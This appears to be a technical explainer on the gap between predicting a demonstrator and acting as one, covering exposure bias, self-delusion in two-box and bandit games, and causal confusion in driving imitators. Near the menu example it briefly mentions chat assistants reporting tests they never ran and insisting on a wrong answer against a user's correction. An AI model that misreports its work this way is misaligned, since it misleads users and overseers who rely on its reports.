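# The gap between predicting a scripted agent and behaving as that agent

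## Predicting a speaker's next line and speaking as that speaker

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers train the model by running it on an enormous amount of human writing and adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that did come next. A model trained this way is a *predictor*. It can also generate text through *sampling*, in which software draws a token at random according to the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A chatbot needs little more than this loop. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, list two additions: a turn-taking system that inserts a person's messages, and an opening text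 that sets the conversation up as a script.

A model trained on a speaker's recorded turns can predict what that speaker, the *scripted agent*, would say next. When a line sampled from the model is sent to a real person, the prediction becomes an action. The system now speaking in the agent's place can behave quite differently from the agent, even when its predictions are excellent.

In an invented example, a town library runs a help line and keeps the transcripts. In each one, a user asks when the library closes that evening. The Assistant, at this stage a human clerk with the day's timetable on the desk, answers eight o'clock on 70 percent of evenings and five o'clock on the rest. Later the user writes back to say the answer was right. The timetable is a *hidden variable*, something the speaker acted on that the transcript does not contain.

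### From a base model to an Assistant

Pre-training, the long phase of prediction on general text, produces a *base model*. Given the library user's question, a base model might continue with the clerk's answer or with four more questions from other users, because its training did not teach it to take turns. A prompt can narrow the range of likely continuations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a method from 2021 that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request.

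The other way is *fine-tuning*, further training on a narrower set of texts. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model still learns by prediction, but now it predicts chosen example responses. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which developers compute the error on the Assistant's turns and mask all other tokens. The model still uses the library user's question to predict the answer, but training doesn't correct it for failing to predict the question. Most developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is a form of *on-policy training*, which gives the model feedback on sequences it produced itself. The character whose turns the trained model writes is the *Assistant persona*. Marks and colleagues distinguish this character from the AI assistant, which is the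 whole system that people use.

A model can learn either side of a conversation from the same transcripts. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce the human side of about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They measured the fit on a separate collection of conversations by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing among. Their user model scored 7.4, while an assistant model of the same size and family, prompted to play a user, scored 36.3. Starting from a base model also worked better than starting from a model already trained as an assistant, which led them to call base models neutral material for either role.

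Engineers used this arrangement, called *imitation learning*, long before chatbots. A *demonstrator* (the literature usually says expert) drives a car or plays a game, and a model learns to predict the demonstrator's actions from what the demonstrator saw. The model then acts in the demonstrator's place. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, so sampling the next action from a predictor makes it a policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behavior cloning, the most basic method of imitation learning. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. In the paper's formal version, the only effect of an action is to add that token to the text, so there is no library user who replies.

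Such a policy can behave like the clerk in two senses. One is achievement, meaning that users get through the library door as often as they did with the clerk. The other is disposition, meaning that the system acts as the clerk would have, even in situations the transcripts don't cover. For example, if a user asks the Assistant to tell a friend, falsely, that the library is shut, a request found in none of the transcripts, the system declines. A system can match the clerk in one sense but not the other, since an honest system without the timetable can send people to locked doors, and a system with a live feed of the timetable can tell the lie.

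### When the model writes both sides

There is one setting in which a perfect predictor matches its scripts exactly. The chain rule of probability says that the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its items, each taken given everything before it:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

A predictor that gets every factor on the right correct therefore also gets the left side correct. Sampling from such a predictor token by token is then equivalent to sampling from the data, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) state in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*.

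Suppose a perfect predictor writes the library scripts from start to finish, including the user's lines. It writes "eight" in 70 percent of them and "five" in 30 percent. After either answer it writes a satisfied user, since every recorded user was satisfied. The new transcripts have the same make-up as the old ones, so nobody could tell them apart. The missing timetable doesn't matter here, because the library in each script closes whenever the clerk says it does.

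This result is about a predictor that could exist, but training may not find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a simple case in which training fails. They drew a graph with several arms leading out from a centre, gave the model the list of connections and a goal at the tip of one arm, and trained it to write the path from centre to goal. During training the model always saw the correct path so far, so it could fill in most steps by looking up which node follows the last one. Only the step out of the centre needs foresight, and once the model had learned the lookup, it had lost most of the training signal that would have taught it that step. Transformer and Mamba models both failed on new graphs of the same kind. Training the model to predict several tokens ahead without showing it the correct path fixed this in some settings.

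Many later arguments assume a picture of language models that also rests on the chain rule. In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous researcher janus (2022) pointed out that as a model's predictions improve, the text it generates becomes statistically harder to distinguish from its training text, so the model amounts to a simulator of whatever produced that text. The people in the text are simulacra, and their traits need not be the simulator's. For example, a model that is excellent at predicting a careless clerk will write careless answers when it generates the clerk's lines.

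The simulator also does not settle on one character at the outset. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot told to think of an object does not fix on one. It produces answers consistent with its earlier answers, and a player who regenerates the final reveal will sometimes get a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, the opening of a library transcript fits a careful clerk, a bored one and a prankster, and each further line, including those the model wrote, shifts the odds among them.

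Chatbots have had a great deal of reinforcement learning since 2022, which raises the question of how much of this picture still holds. *preface to simulacra and simulators*, a later essay, defends it on the ground that chatbots still begin as base models and still need a prompt to call up an assistant character before rewards can shape it. There is also some evidence from inside the models. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers found a direction in the internal activity of two chat models that distinguishes the Assistant character. When they shifted the activity of the corresponding base models in that direction, the base models began to describe themselves as helpful kinds of human. Marks and colleagues' persona selection model belongs to the same line of thought, and holds that post-training refines one of the many characters a base model can produce.

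### Where a gap can open

The chain-rule argument assumes that the predictor is accurate on every history it is given and that the model writes the user's lines. It applies only to histories that occur in the data. Deployed chat assistants can violate all three conditions.

A model can be less accurate in use than in training because it predicts from different text. In supervised training, it predicts each word from words the clerk really wrote. In use, it predicts from its own words, so after an early mistake it is continuing a text no clerk produced. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) calls this mismatch *exposure bias*. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the standard arithmetic. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong token within 200 is above 86 percent.

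That figure probably overstates the problem, since it assumes a single right answer and counts every departure from it as an error. A clerk who types "until 8" instead of "till eight" has made no mistake. Models also recover from errors. In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), a language model given long passages with the words shuffled still went on to write fairly good text. But developers still worry about the problem. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) uses a current remedy, on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes and a teacher model supplies the targets at the points the small model reaches.

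If the library uses a perfect predictor to answer a real user, the model still answers "eight" 70 percent of the time, but its answers no longer depend on the timetable. It is right on 58 percent of evenings (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), whereas the clerk was always right. Better prediction cannot raise this figure, because the text before the answer contains no clue about which answer is correct that evening. Always answering "eight" would be more accurate than imitating the clerk this way, since it would be right on 70 percent of evenings.

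The same thing can happen to models that use tools. For *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on transcripts containing tool calls without running the tools during that stage. Each recorded result matched the call in the transcript, but in use a live tool responds to whatever call the model makes. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) points out that an agent has to anticipate what will happen after its action, while ordinary pre-training teaches only how text continues.

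An assistant's performance can depend heavily on which model plays the user. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solve coding and mathematics problems in conversation with a simulated user. The same assistant scored 74.6 percent when the user was a prompted chat assistant and 57.4 percent when the user was a model built for the role, which phrases requests in the roundabout way people do. Both users were simulated, so these scores don't measure how GPT-4o performs with real people.

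The last gap arises in situations the scripts don't cover. For example, a user of the live system will eventually report that the library door is locked. No transcript contains such a message, so the transcripts don't determine what the Assistant should write next. Two models that match the transcripts perfectly could respond differently, with one apologising and the other insisting that the library is open. The lie to the friend is another such case, and most questions about disposition also concern situations outside the scripts.

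### Seeing an action and setting one

The model's prediction after "eight" should depend on who wrote the word. If the clerk wrote it, the library is certainly open until eight, but if the model drew it at random, the chance is still 70 percent.

The difference is between conditioning on an event and intervening on it. *Conditioning* means updating beliefs by treating the event as evidence about what caused it. If a woman who reads the forecast every morning picks up an umbrella on her way out, anyone who sees her has reason to expect rain. An *intervention*, written as do(a) in the literature, is an action set from outside, so it is evidence about its effects but not about hidden causes. If a friend puts the umbrella in her hand at the door, she will stay drier in a shower, but her carrying it is no longer evidence about the weather.

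Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, argue that a model's own lines are interventions, while the user's lines are ordinary observations. A plain sequence predictor conditions on both in the same way. This leads to *self-delusion*, in which the model treats its own action as evidence for something only the demonstrator knew. After writing "eight" by chance as the closing time, the library model continues as though the time came from a timetable, and at half past five it tells the user there is no hurry. The problem shrinks when the conversation reveals the hidden facts. If the user had pasted the timetable into the question, the answer would carry no further information about the hours, whoever wrote it.

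*Causal confusion* is a separate failure, in which an imitator relies on a cue that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. Suppose the help line's software prints "evening desk" at the top of each transcript on late-opening days. A model can predict the clerk's answer perfectly from that header, on new transcripts as well as old, until an update makes the software print it every day. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found imitators that predicted recorded actions better but performed worse when in control. In their cases the cue became unreliable because the imitator's own actions changed what it saw.

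These failures overlap in practice but have different remedies. De Haan and colleagues think causal confusion often lies behind the trouble imitators have once they leave the demonstrator's path, which is also where exposure bias causes errors. Exposure bias disappears if the model predicts the demonstrator accurately on the histories the model itself creates. Fixing causal confusion requires breaking the link between cue and action, for instance by changing the header and asking the clerk what the answer would be. Self-delusion is harder to remove. According to Ortega and colleagues, when a hidden variable is present, the bias remains however expressive the model is and however much recorded data it gets. They produce it in an example with only two boxes and one prize.

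## Taking one's own guess for knowledge in a two-box game and a bandit

One box holds a prize and the other a frog. A demonstrator who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. The prize's position, θ, is box 1 or box 2 with equal probability. Recordings of the game omit θ and show only which box the demonstrator opened, a, and what was inside, o. Ortega and colleagues chose this game because self-delusion requires at least three variables, and the game has exactly three.

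A model trained on the recordings predicts them as well as anyone could without knowing θ. Before the demonstrator moves, the model gives each box probability 1/2. Once the demonstrator has opened box 1, only one arrangement fits that choice, so the model predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

When the model has to choose a box itself, it assigns both boxes equal probability, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If the software adds this choice to the history as if a demonstrator had made it, the model predicts a prize with certainty, as before, but half the time the box contains a frog.

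The error comes from the step in which the model works out θ from a. Under conditioning, the chance of a prize is

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta \mid a) = 1,$$

because the demonstrator's habits make P(θ | a) equal to 1 for the box that was opened. A choice made by intervention carries no news about θ, which keeps its original probabilities:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta) = 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

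People may have a similar correction built in. Ortega and colleagues mention a hypothesis that the brain sends its sensory system a copy of each motor command, so that it doesn't mistake its own movements for outside events. This would explain why people can't tickle themselves.

Once the player has seen what is in the box, conditioning weighs each possible position of the prize like this:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta) \cdot P(a \mid \theta) \cdot P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

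Intervention weighs it like this:

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta) \cdot P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The symbol ∝ means that the weights on the right must still be scaled to add up to 1. The only difference is that intervention removes the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the demonstrator would have made this choice if θ were the truth.

The first formula fails when box 1 turns out to hold a frog. The frog rules out box 1, and the choice of box 1 rules out box 2, because a demonstrator who knew the prize was in box 2 would have opened that one. Both weights are zero, so they can't be scaled to add up to 1. The second formula gives the sensible answer, that the prize is in box 2.

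Intervention corrects the model's predictions but doesn't help it pick the right box. Without access to θ, its first pick is right half the time under either formula. The choice of formula affects behaviour only when the model has more moves to make.

### Twenty rounds with five arms

Ortega and colleagues' second example, which has many moves, is a multi-armed bandit, a slot machine with several arms that each pay out at their own rate. Of its five arms, the best pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The demonstrator knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model's input includes the pulls and rewards but not which arm is best.

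Suppose the model pulls arm 3 first and gets no reward. Under conditioning, the weight on "arm 3 is best" is the prior, times the chance that a demonstrator would pull arm 3, times the chance of no reward, or 1/5 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03. Each of the other four arms gets 1/5 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015, so together they get 0.06. The model's belief that arm 3 is best therefore rises from 1/5 to 0.03/0.09, or 1/3, even though the pull earned no reward.

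Under intervention, the middle factor drops out. Arm 3 then has weight 1/5 × 0.25 = 0.05 and each of the other four arms has weight 1/5 × 0.75 = 0.15, so belief in arm 3 falls to 0.05/0.65, or 1/13.

In the conditioning calculation, the model's own pull counts as six-to-one evidence for arm 3, and the missing reward counts as only three-to-one evidence against it. So each further unrewarded pull of arm 3 doubles the odds on that arm relative to any other.

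| Unrewarded pulls of one arm in a row | Belief that it is the best arm, conditioning | Belief that it is the best arm, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/13 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/37 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/109 |

The rising belief also makes the model more likely to pull the same arm again, and that pull counts as more evidence. Intervention breaks this loop and amounts to Thompson sampling, in which the player samples a candidate for the best arm from its current belief and acts as the demonstrator would if that arm were the best. Under broad conditions, the player's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's.

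Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method, with arm 1 the best. In the last ten rounds, the model pulled arm 1 zero, ten and zero times in the conditioning runs, and nine, eight and eight times in the intervening runs. In one conditioning run the model pulled arm 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds and collected five rewards.

Six short runs can illustrate a pattern but can't measure how common it is. The results of the intervening runs also seem partly due to luck. A model that has correctly identified the best arm should pull it in about six rounds out of ten, as the demonstrator does, but in these runs the model pulled it in eight or nine.

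In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network with a memory on the same bandit, with episodes of 100 rounds and ten repetitions. The network's choices closely matched the exact conditioning formula, so it had learned to predict the demonstrator about as well as possible. But when it had to pull the arms itself, it did much worse than the demonstrator. A shortage of data can't explain this, because they generated new demonstrations for every training step.

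In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran the game for 2,000 rounds, with 100 trials at each setting. Their imitators were the two formulas, computed exactly, so training errors could not affect the results. They varied how often the demonstrator made mistakes and how often the feedback was misleading. The intervening imitator matched the demonstrator wherever the feedback carried any information. The conditioning imitator matched it at some settings and failed at others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it picked an arm at random in the first round and kept pulling it, which Swamy and colleagues call latching. It was therefore right in about one episode in five.

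The arithmetic helps explain the sharp boundary. When a conditioning model pulls a wrong arm, it treats the pull as evidence for that arm, while the rewards are mostly evidence against it. With the numbers from Ortega and colleagues' bandit, each such pull multiplies the odds on the wrong arm over the best one by 6, and the reward or lack of one then divides them by about 1.7 on average. A model that has settled on a wrong arm therefore tends to become more certain of it, and more rounds don't help. If the rewards were informative enough to outweigh the pulls, the same model would abandon the wrong arm. A small change in either number can determine which of these happens.

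A more accurate demonstrator can therefore make a worse teacher. If the demonstrator never errs, a conditioning model treats a single pull as conclusive evidence of which arm is best. Vuorio and colleagues varied the randomness of both the demonstrator and the machine, and found that conditioning performed as well as the demonstrator only when the demonstrator was noisier than the machine. Swamy and colleagues also found that conditioning worked in a wider range of settings as the demonstrator made more mistakes.

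According to Ortega and colleagues, the same mistake recurs if we try to fix it by having the model predict what happens in episodes that end in a win and then act on that prediction. Whoever sets the goal doesn't know θ either, so choosing the goal is also an intervention. If some machines never pay out, for example, a model that conditions on a win will infer that the machine in front of it is one that can pay out.

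### The menu conversation

Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined conversation. A customer asks a fast-food assistant what is on the menu, and the assistant says cheeseburgers. The customer says no, it's tacos, and the assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, the assistant says cheeseburgers.

Their formal version has four words, here called w₁ to w₄. People supply the first and third, the model supplies the second, and the model then has to predict the fourth. The hidden variable θ might be a menu on the wall, an intention or a mood. A plain predictor in effect weighs the possibilities for θ like this:

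$$P(\theta \mid w_1, w_2, w_3) \propto P(\theta) \cdot P(w_1 \mid \theta) \cdot P(w_2 \mid \theta, w_1) \cdot P(w_3 \mid \theta, w_1, w_2)$$

If the model wrote the second word, the correct weighting is

$$P(\theta \mid w_1, do(w_2), w_3) \propto P(\theta) \cdot P(w_1 \mid \theta) \cdot P(w_3 \mid \theta, w_1, w_2)$$

The factor for the second word drops out, as the factor for the pull did in the bandit. The first and third words remain as evidence because people who knew θ wrote them. The two weightings generally lead to different predictions for the fourth word.

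The difference can be large. Suppose the restaurant serves cheeseburgers on half of all days and tacos on the rest. In the training transcripts, staff name the right dish 99 percent of the time, and customers reading the board get it right 90 percent of the time. The model draws "cheeseburgers" at random and the customer answers "tacos". Conditioning gives cheeseburgers a weight of 0.99 × 0.1 and tacos a weight of 0.01 × 0.9, so the probability of cheeseburgers is about 92 percent. In effect, the model overrules a customer who can see the board because a member of staff seems to have said otherwise. With intervention, the probability of tacos is 90 percent.

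No real model produced the menu conversation, so it is not evidence about how often this happens. Ortega and colleagues expect a large effect when the conversation is ambiguous about θ and the model cannot get more information. Chat assistants that report running a test they never ran may be an example of this effect.

Labelling who wrote each line doesn't solve the problem. Ortega and colleagues suggest thinking of a word and its intervened version as two different symbols. Three words drawn from a two-word vocabulary can form 8 histories, but 64 if each word may be observed or intervened, and the model needs the right training signal for every one. Chat software marks the Assistant's turns, but in supervised fine-tuning the same mark precedes lines written by a demonstrator who knew θ, so the model can't tell from the mark that the latest line was only a guess.

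A slower version of the same loop occurs when a model's text ends up on the web and a later model trains on it, learning the guesses as though informed people had written them.

### Asking the demonstrator

The do-operator requires a causal model of the game, which a language model trained on transcripts is not given. Using a method they call factual and counterfactual teaching, Ortega and colleagues get the right predictions from ordinary training, provided that someone can question the demonstrator.

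In the bandit, the trainers draw a best arm and tell the demonstrator, but not the model. The model gives a probability for each arm the demonstrator might pull next, then pulls an arm drawn from those probabilities. The demonstrator then reveals which arm they would have pulled at that point. Training raises the probability the model gave to that answer, which is not used again in the episode. This is the counterfactual signal, because the demonstrator never makes that pull. The factual signal comes from the arm the model did pull. The machine responds to that pull, and training corrects the model's prediction of the reward against the real outcome. The next round continues from the model's pull.

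The method works because every past pull in the histories came from a player who didn't know the best arm, so the pulls carry no information about it beyond what the rewards reveal. A model that learns to predict such histories well learns not to treat its own pulls as evidence of which arm is best. Ortega and colleagues prove that, with a flexible enough model, the trained predictions equal those given by the intervention formula.

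If the demonstrator pulls an arm in the first round and gets nothing, it pulls the same arm next about 27 percent of the time. If the model makes that first pull and gets nothing, the demonstrator names that arm next about 14 percent of the time. The recorded history is the same in both cases. A model trained only on recordings is trained only on the first case, so it learns 27 percent.

An older algorithm, DAgger, also asks a demonstrator about situations the learner has reached, though its purpose was to help learners that drift into unfamiliar ones. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) tried a related remedy on a padlock game, training a predictor on its own play.

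### Why more recordings don't help

Recordings can't replace the demonstrator's answers. Suppose the recorded demonstrator pulled arm 1 first, and the model draws arm 3. The recording doesn't show what reward arm 3 would have given, or what the demonstrator would have done next. Switching to a recording that starts with arm 3 would bring the demonstrator's knowledge back in. Arm 3 was the best arm in 60 percent of those recordings, since that is mostly why the demonstrator pulled it. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence of pulls and rewards would have this problem.

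The two-box game shows this limit even more clearly. Suppose instead that nobody places the prize beforehand, and a conjuror slips it into whichever box the player opens. The recordings would be identical to those of the original game, with half showing a prize in box 1 and half a prize in box 2. But in the conjuror's game, it is correct to be certain that the prize is in the opened box, whoever opened it. Ortega and colleagues show formally that if the choice of box comes before θ in the causal order, intervening on the choice determines where the prize is. A model can't tell from the recordings which game a player is in, so it needs some other source of that information.

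In 2021 Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem. Vuorio and colleagues proved that it is possible under strong assumptions. The hidden variable must stay fixed within each recording, and there must be infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long and each repeating every action in every situation infinitely often. In an endless recording of the bandit, the payout rates reveal the best arm, whatever the demonstrator prefers. A model in use can then find the recordings whose payouts resemble those it has seen so far, and copy their demonstrators. This method doesn't help in the two-box game, because its recordings end after one move.

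Knowledge of the causal structure may also substitute for the demonstrator. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm that determines from a causal diagram whether imitation is possible when the demonstrator and imitator observe different things. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) used such diagrams to choose what simulated robots should attend to in tasks such as walking through a maze in a hidden wind. Imitators that ignored the causal structure almost never reached the goal, while two new methods that used it averaged 90 percent of the demonstrator's success rate.

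Even with the same diagram, a basic imitator reached 89 percent of the demonstrator's success rate on a medium maze and only 31 percent on a much longer task, because small errors accumulated. Tagor and colleagues also knew the diagram because they had built the test environments. It is hard to see where anyone would get such a diagram for everything people knew when they wrote the text on the web.

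### Practice and longer histories

An imitator can also learn by acting, even without a demonstrator to ask. In the practical method of Vuorio and colleagues, the model first acts in the environment, and a second network learns to infer the hidden variable from how the environment responds. The model doesn't know the hidden variable while it practises, so its actions can't reveal it. The second network then estimates the hidden variable for each of the demonstrator's recordings, and the model learns what the demonstrator does in each case.

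Vuorio and colleagues tested this on three simulated control tasks: a moon lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, a runner with a hidden target speed, and a four-legged robot with a hidden goal. Their method clearly beat plain imitation, matched DAgger on two of the tasks and came close on the third. But it requires the model to practise in the environment where it will work, which is easier to arrange for a simulated lander than for a help line.

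Swamy and colleagues give the general argument for interaction, which can mean questioning the demonstrator or just trying things in the environment. If a long enough history reveals the hidden variable and early mistakes are recoverable, an imitator trained with interaction can match the demonstrator's average performance in the long run. For an imitator trained on recordings alone, their guarantee adds up all the errors since the start of the episode, and they prove that the loss is that large in some problems. They conclude that interaction is necessary. The theorem of Vuorio and colleagues is an exception, but it requires endless recordings, so Swamy and colleagues are probably right for data that anyone could collect.

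An imitator needs a longer history to work out what it can't see, but that history also contains its own actions. In two simulated running tasks, Swamy and colleagues gave imitators either the current observation or the last five steps. With five steps, imitators trained on recordings did worse on average in both tasks, while those trained with DAgger did not get sharply worse. Each condition was repeated only four times. Still, robotics researchers have reported this problem often enough that, according to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation. *BPP*'s remedy is to give the robot a few meaningful frames from its past, which keeps the memory but leaves out most of the misleading patterns.

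Both 2022 papers assume that the hidden variable stays the same throughout an episode. This may not hold when a driver's surroundings change from one street to the next or a conversation changes topic. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) drops the assumption and treats the two earlier settings as special cases.

### Demonstrators who know too much

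If the boxes were made of glass, self-delusion would disappear, as it does when a library user pastes the timetable into the question. Conditioning and intervening then give the same prediction:

$$P(o \mid \theta, a) = P(o \mid \theta, do(a))$$

The same holds if the demonstrator had no private information. It holds approximately if the observations contain enough information to infer θ, which Ortega and colleagues think is true in many practical domains.

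How much an imitator needs to observe is partly an empirical question. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained demonstrators that saw the full state of a simulator and imitators that saw only the last three camera images. In their theory, imitation does well when the hidden state changes predictably, because the imitator can then infer it from the images. Random changes can leave an error that more training cannot remove. In simulated walking tasks, imitation became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as the researchers added noise to the motors. Training the demonstrator with extra motor noise sometimes helped the imitator.

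The repair with do(a) also doesn't make an imitator seek information it lacks. Suppose a player may pay a small fee to lift a lid and look inside. A demonstrator who already knows where the prize is never pays, so none of the recordings show anyone looking. An imitator with perfectly corrected beliefs about θ would still never look, because it only does what some informed demonstrator would do. Song and colleagues list this as a well-documented failure of imitating informed experts.

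One answer is to withhold information from the demonstrator as well. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people steer a robot arm to put shaped pegs into matching holes. Some demonstrators saw camera images with the hole's shape masked out, so they had to feel their way in. The imitator always saw the full images. After training on a square and a star, the arm that had copied sighted demonstrators inserted a plus-shaped peg 20 percent of the time and an ellipse 17 percent of the time, compared with 100 and 96 percent for the arm that had copied blindfolded demonstrators.

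The blindfold has to suit the task. When Zisselman and colleagues used heavy image noise instead of a mask, the demonstrators succeeded only 58 percent of the time, and the robot did poorly even on the shapes it had trained on. The experiment shows the benefit of recording someone who has to search, but it doesn't directly test self-delusion, since the robot could see the hole all along.

Language-model training now has a version of the informed demonstrator in on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student model that has also seen the reference solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured the teacher's advantage on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. When teacher and student continued from partial answers that had gone wrong, the teacher recovered a correct answer in 77 percent of cases and the student in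 37 percent.

This resembles counterfactual teaching because the student writes the text, but the result depends on how training scores the student against the teacher. Under the scoring rule analysed in that paper, the student does best by matching the teacher's average behaviour over all the reference solutions that might apply. That average keeps the student's uncertainty, and the scoring in counterfactual teaching has the same optimum. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) analyses the reverse rule, which rewards the student for concentrating on what the teacher considers likely, and finds that the student picks up the teacher's confidence without the teacher's evidence. The type of model seems to matter too. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, reports that the same privileged information helped instruction-tuned models but harmed models trained to reason at length.

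## Driving networks that copy the wrong cue

The imitators in the two-box game failed because they lacked information the demonstrator had, but an imitator can also fail because it has an input the demonstrator never used. De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets the full view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other gets the same view with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded driving well. On the road, the network with the masked dashboard drives well, but the one with the full view doesn't, because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

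In the recordings, the light is an excellent cue. Braking lasts for many frames, so a driver whose brake light is on will usually still be braking in the next frame. In this causal graph, the arrows run from cause to effect:

$$\text{light}_t \leftarrow \text{brake}_{t-1} \leftarrow \text{pedestrian}_{t-1} \rightarrow \text{pedestrian}_t \rightarrow \text{brake}_t$$

A pedestrian who is in the road at one moment is usually still there at the next, so the light and the driver's next action have a common cause. But the light does not cause the driver to brake. If a mechanic switched it on by hand, the driver would not brake in response. P(brake | light on) is therefore close to 1, while P(brake | do(light on)) is the ordinary rate of braking.

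When the network takes over, its rule makes the light a cause of braking. The light comes on only after braking, and the network brakes only when the light is on, so a car that isn't braking never starts to. The network with the masked view can't use the light, so it has to detect the pedestrian to predict braking, which is why it does better with less information.

### Planting a cue in five tasks

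De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: getting an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged hopping robot (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Each task had two versions, with identical networks and demonstrations. In one version, the input included the previous action, as an extra number or as a digit printed on the game screen. The other version replaced the number with random noise and left the digit off the screen.

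All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. When they took control, the networks without the planted cue approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Those with the cue needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network with the cue had lower held-out error but scored worse.

Recordings alone did not reveal which inputs determined the demonstrator's actions. In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the next action, while the two real causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits. A standard statistical test measures how much information each input adds when the previous state and action are already known. All three figures then fell below 0.03 bits, because the car's current state follows almost entirely from its previous state and action. The test would therefore suggest that the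 demonstrator used none of these inputs, including the two real causes.

The repair therefore relies on intervention. With n inputs, each of which either matters to the demonstrator or doesn't, there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to cover all of them by hiding a random subset of the inputs on each training example and marking which ones were missing. They then used one of two methods to find the subset that mattered to the demonstrator. In the first, they let the network play whole episodes with different subsets visible and favoured those that earned more reward. In the second, they found the situations where the differently masked versions disagreed most and asked the demonstrator what to do there.

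Playing episodes closed most of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper after a few dozen attempts, and the search identified the true causes. Asking the demonstrator closed part of the gap and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

The Atari games were harder because the input is an image, which De Haan and colleagues first had to compress into 30 or 50 numbers. Playing episodes removed the harm done by the cue in Pong and UpNDown, but asking the demonstrator didn't work in any of the games. The method also depends on inputs that keep the cue separate from the real causes. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs, the score fell from −137 to −145 for playing episodes and from −140 to −165 for asking the demonstrator.

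### Stopped cars that stay stopped

A planted cue shows that the failure is possible, but not that it happens in ordinary driving data. De Haan and colleagues cite Dequan Wang and colleagues' results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one without it (0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). When controlling the car, it covered about half the distance the other network did and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the collision counts varied widely.

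*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar cue, the car's own speed. The network received a camera image and the current speed, which it needed to judge whether to accelerate or brake. But a car waiting at a red light in one frame is almost always still waiting in the next. The network learned that a car at low speed doesn't accelerate, so it stopped too often and had trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the *inertia problem*.

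Codevilla and colleagues tested their networks in a driving simulator and counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with more training data. In most conditions, networks trained on 10 hours of driving did better than those trained on 100. The researchers think this happened because the extra hours added little variety.

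To fix this, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would learn to infer movement from the scene. In an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 percent on empty roads and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

### Copying the last action

In a closely related failure, the *copycat problem*, an imitator learns to repeat the demonstrator's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, expect it whenever the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the imitator can work out the previous action from what it sees.

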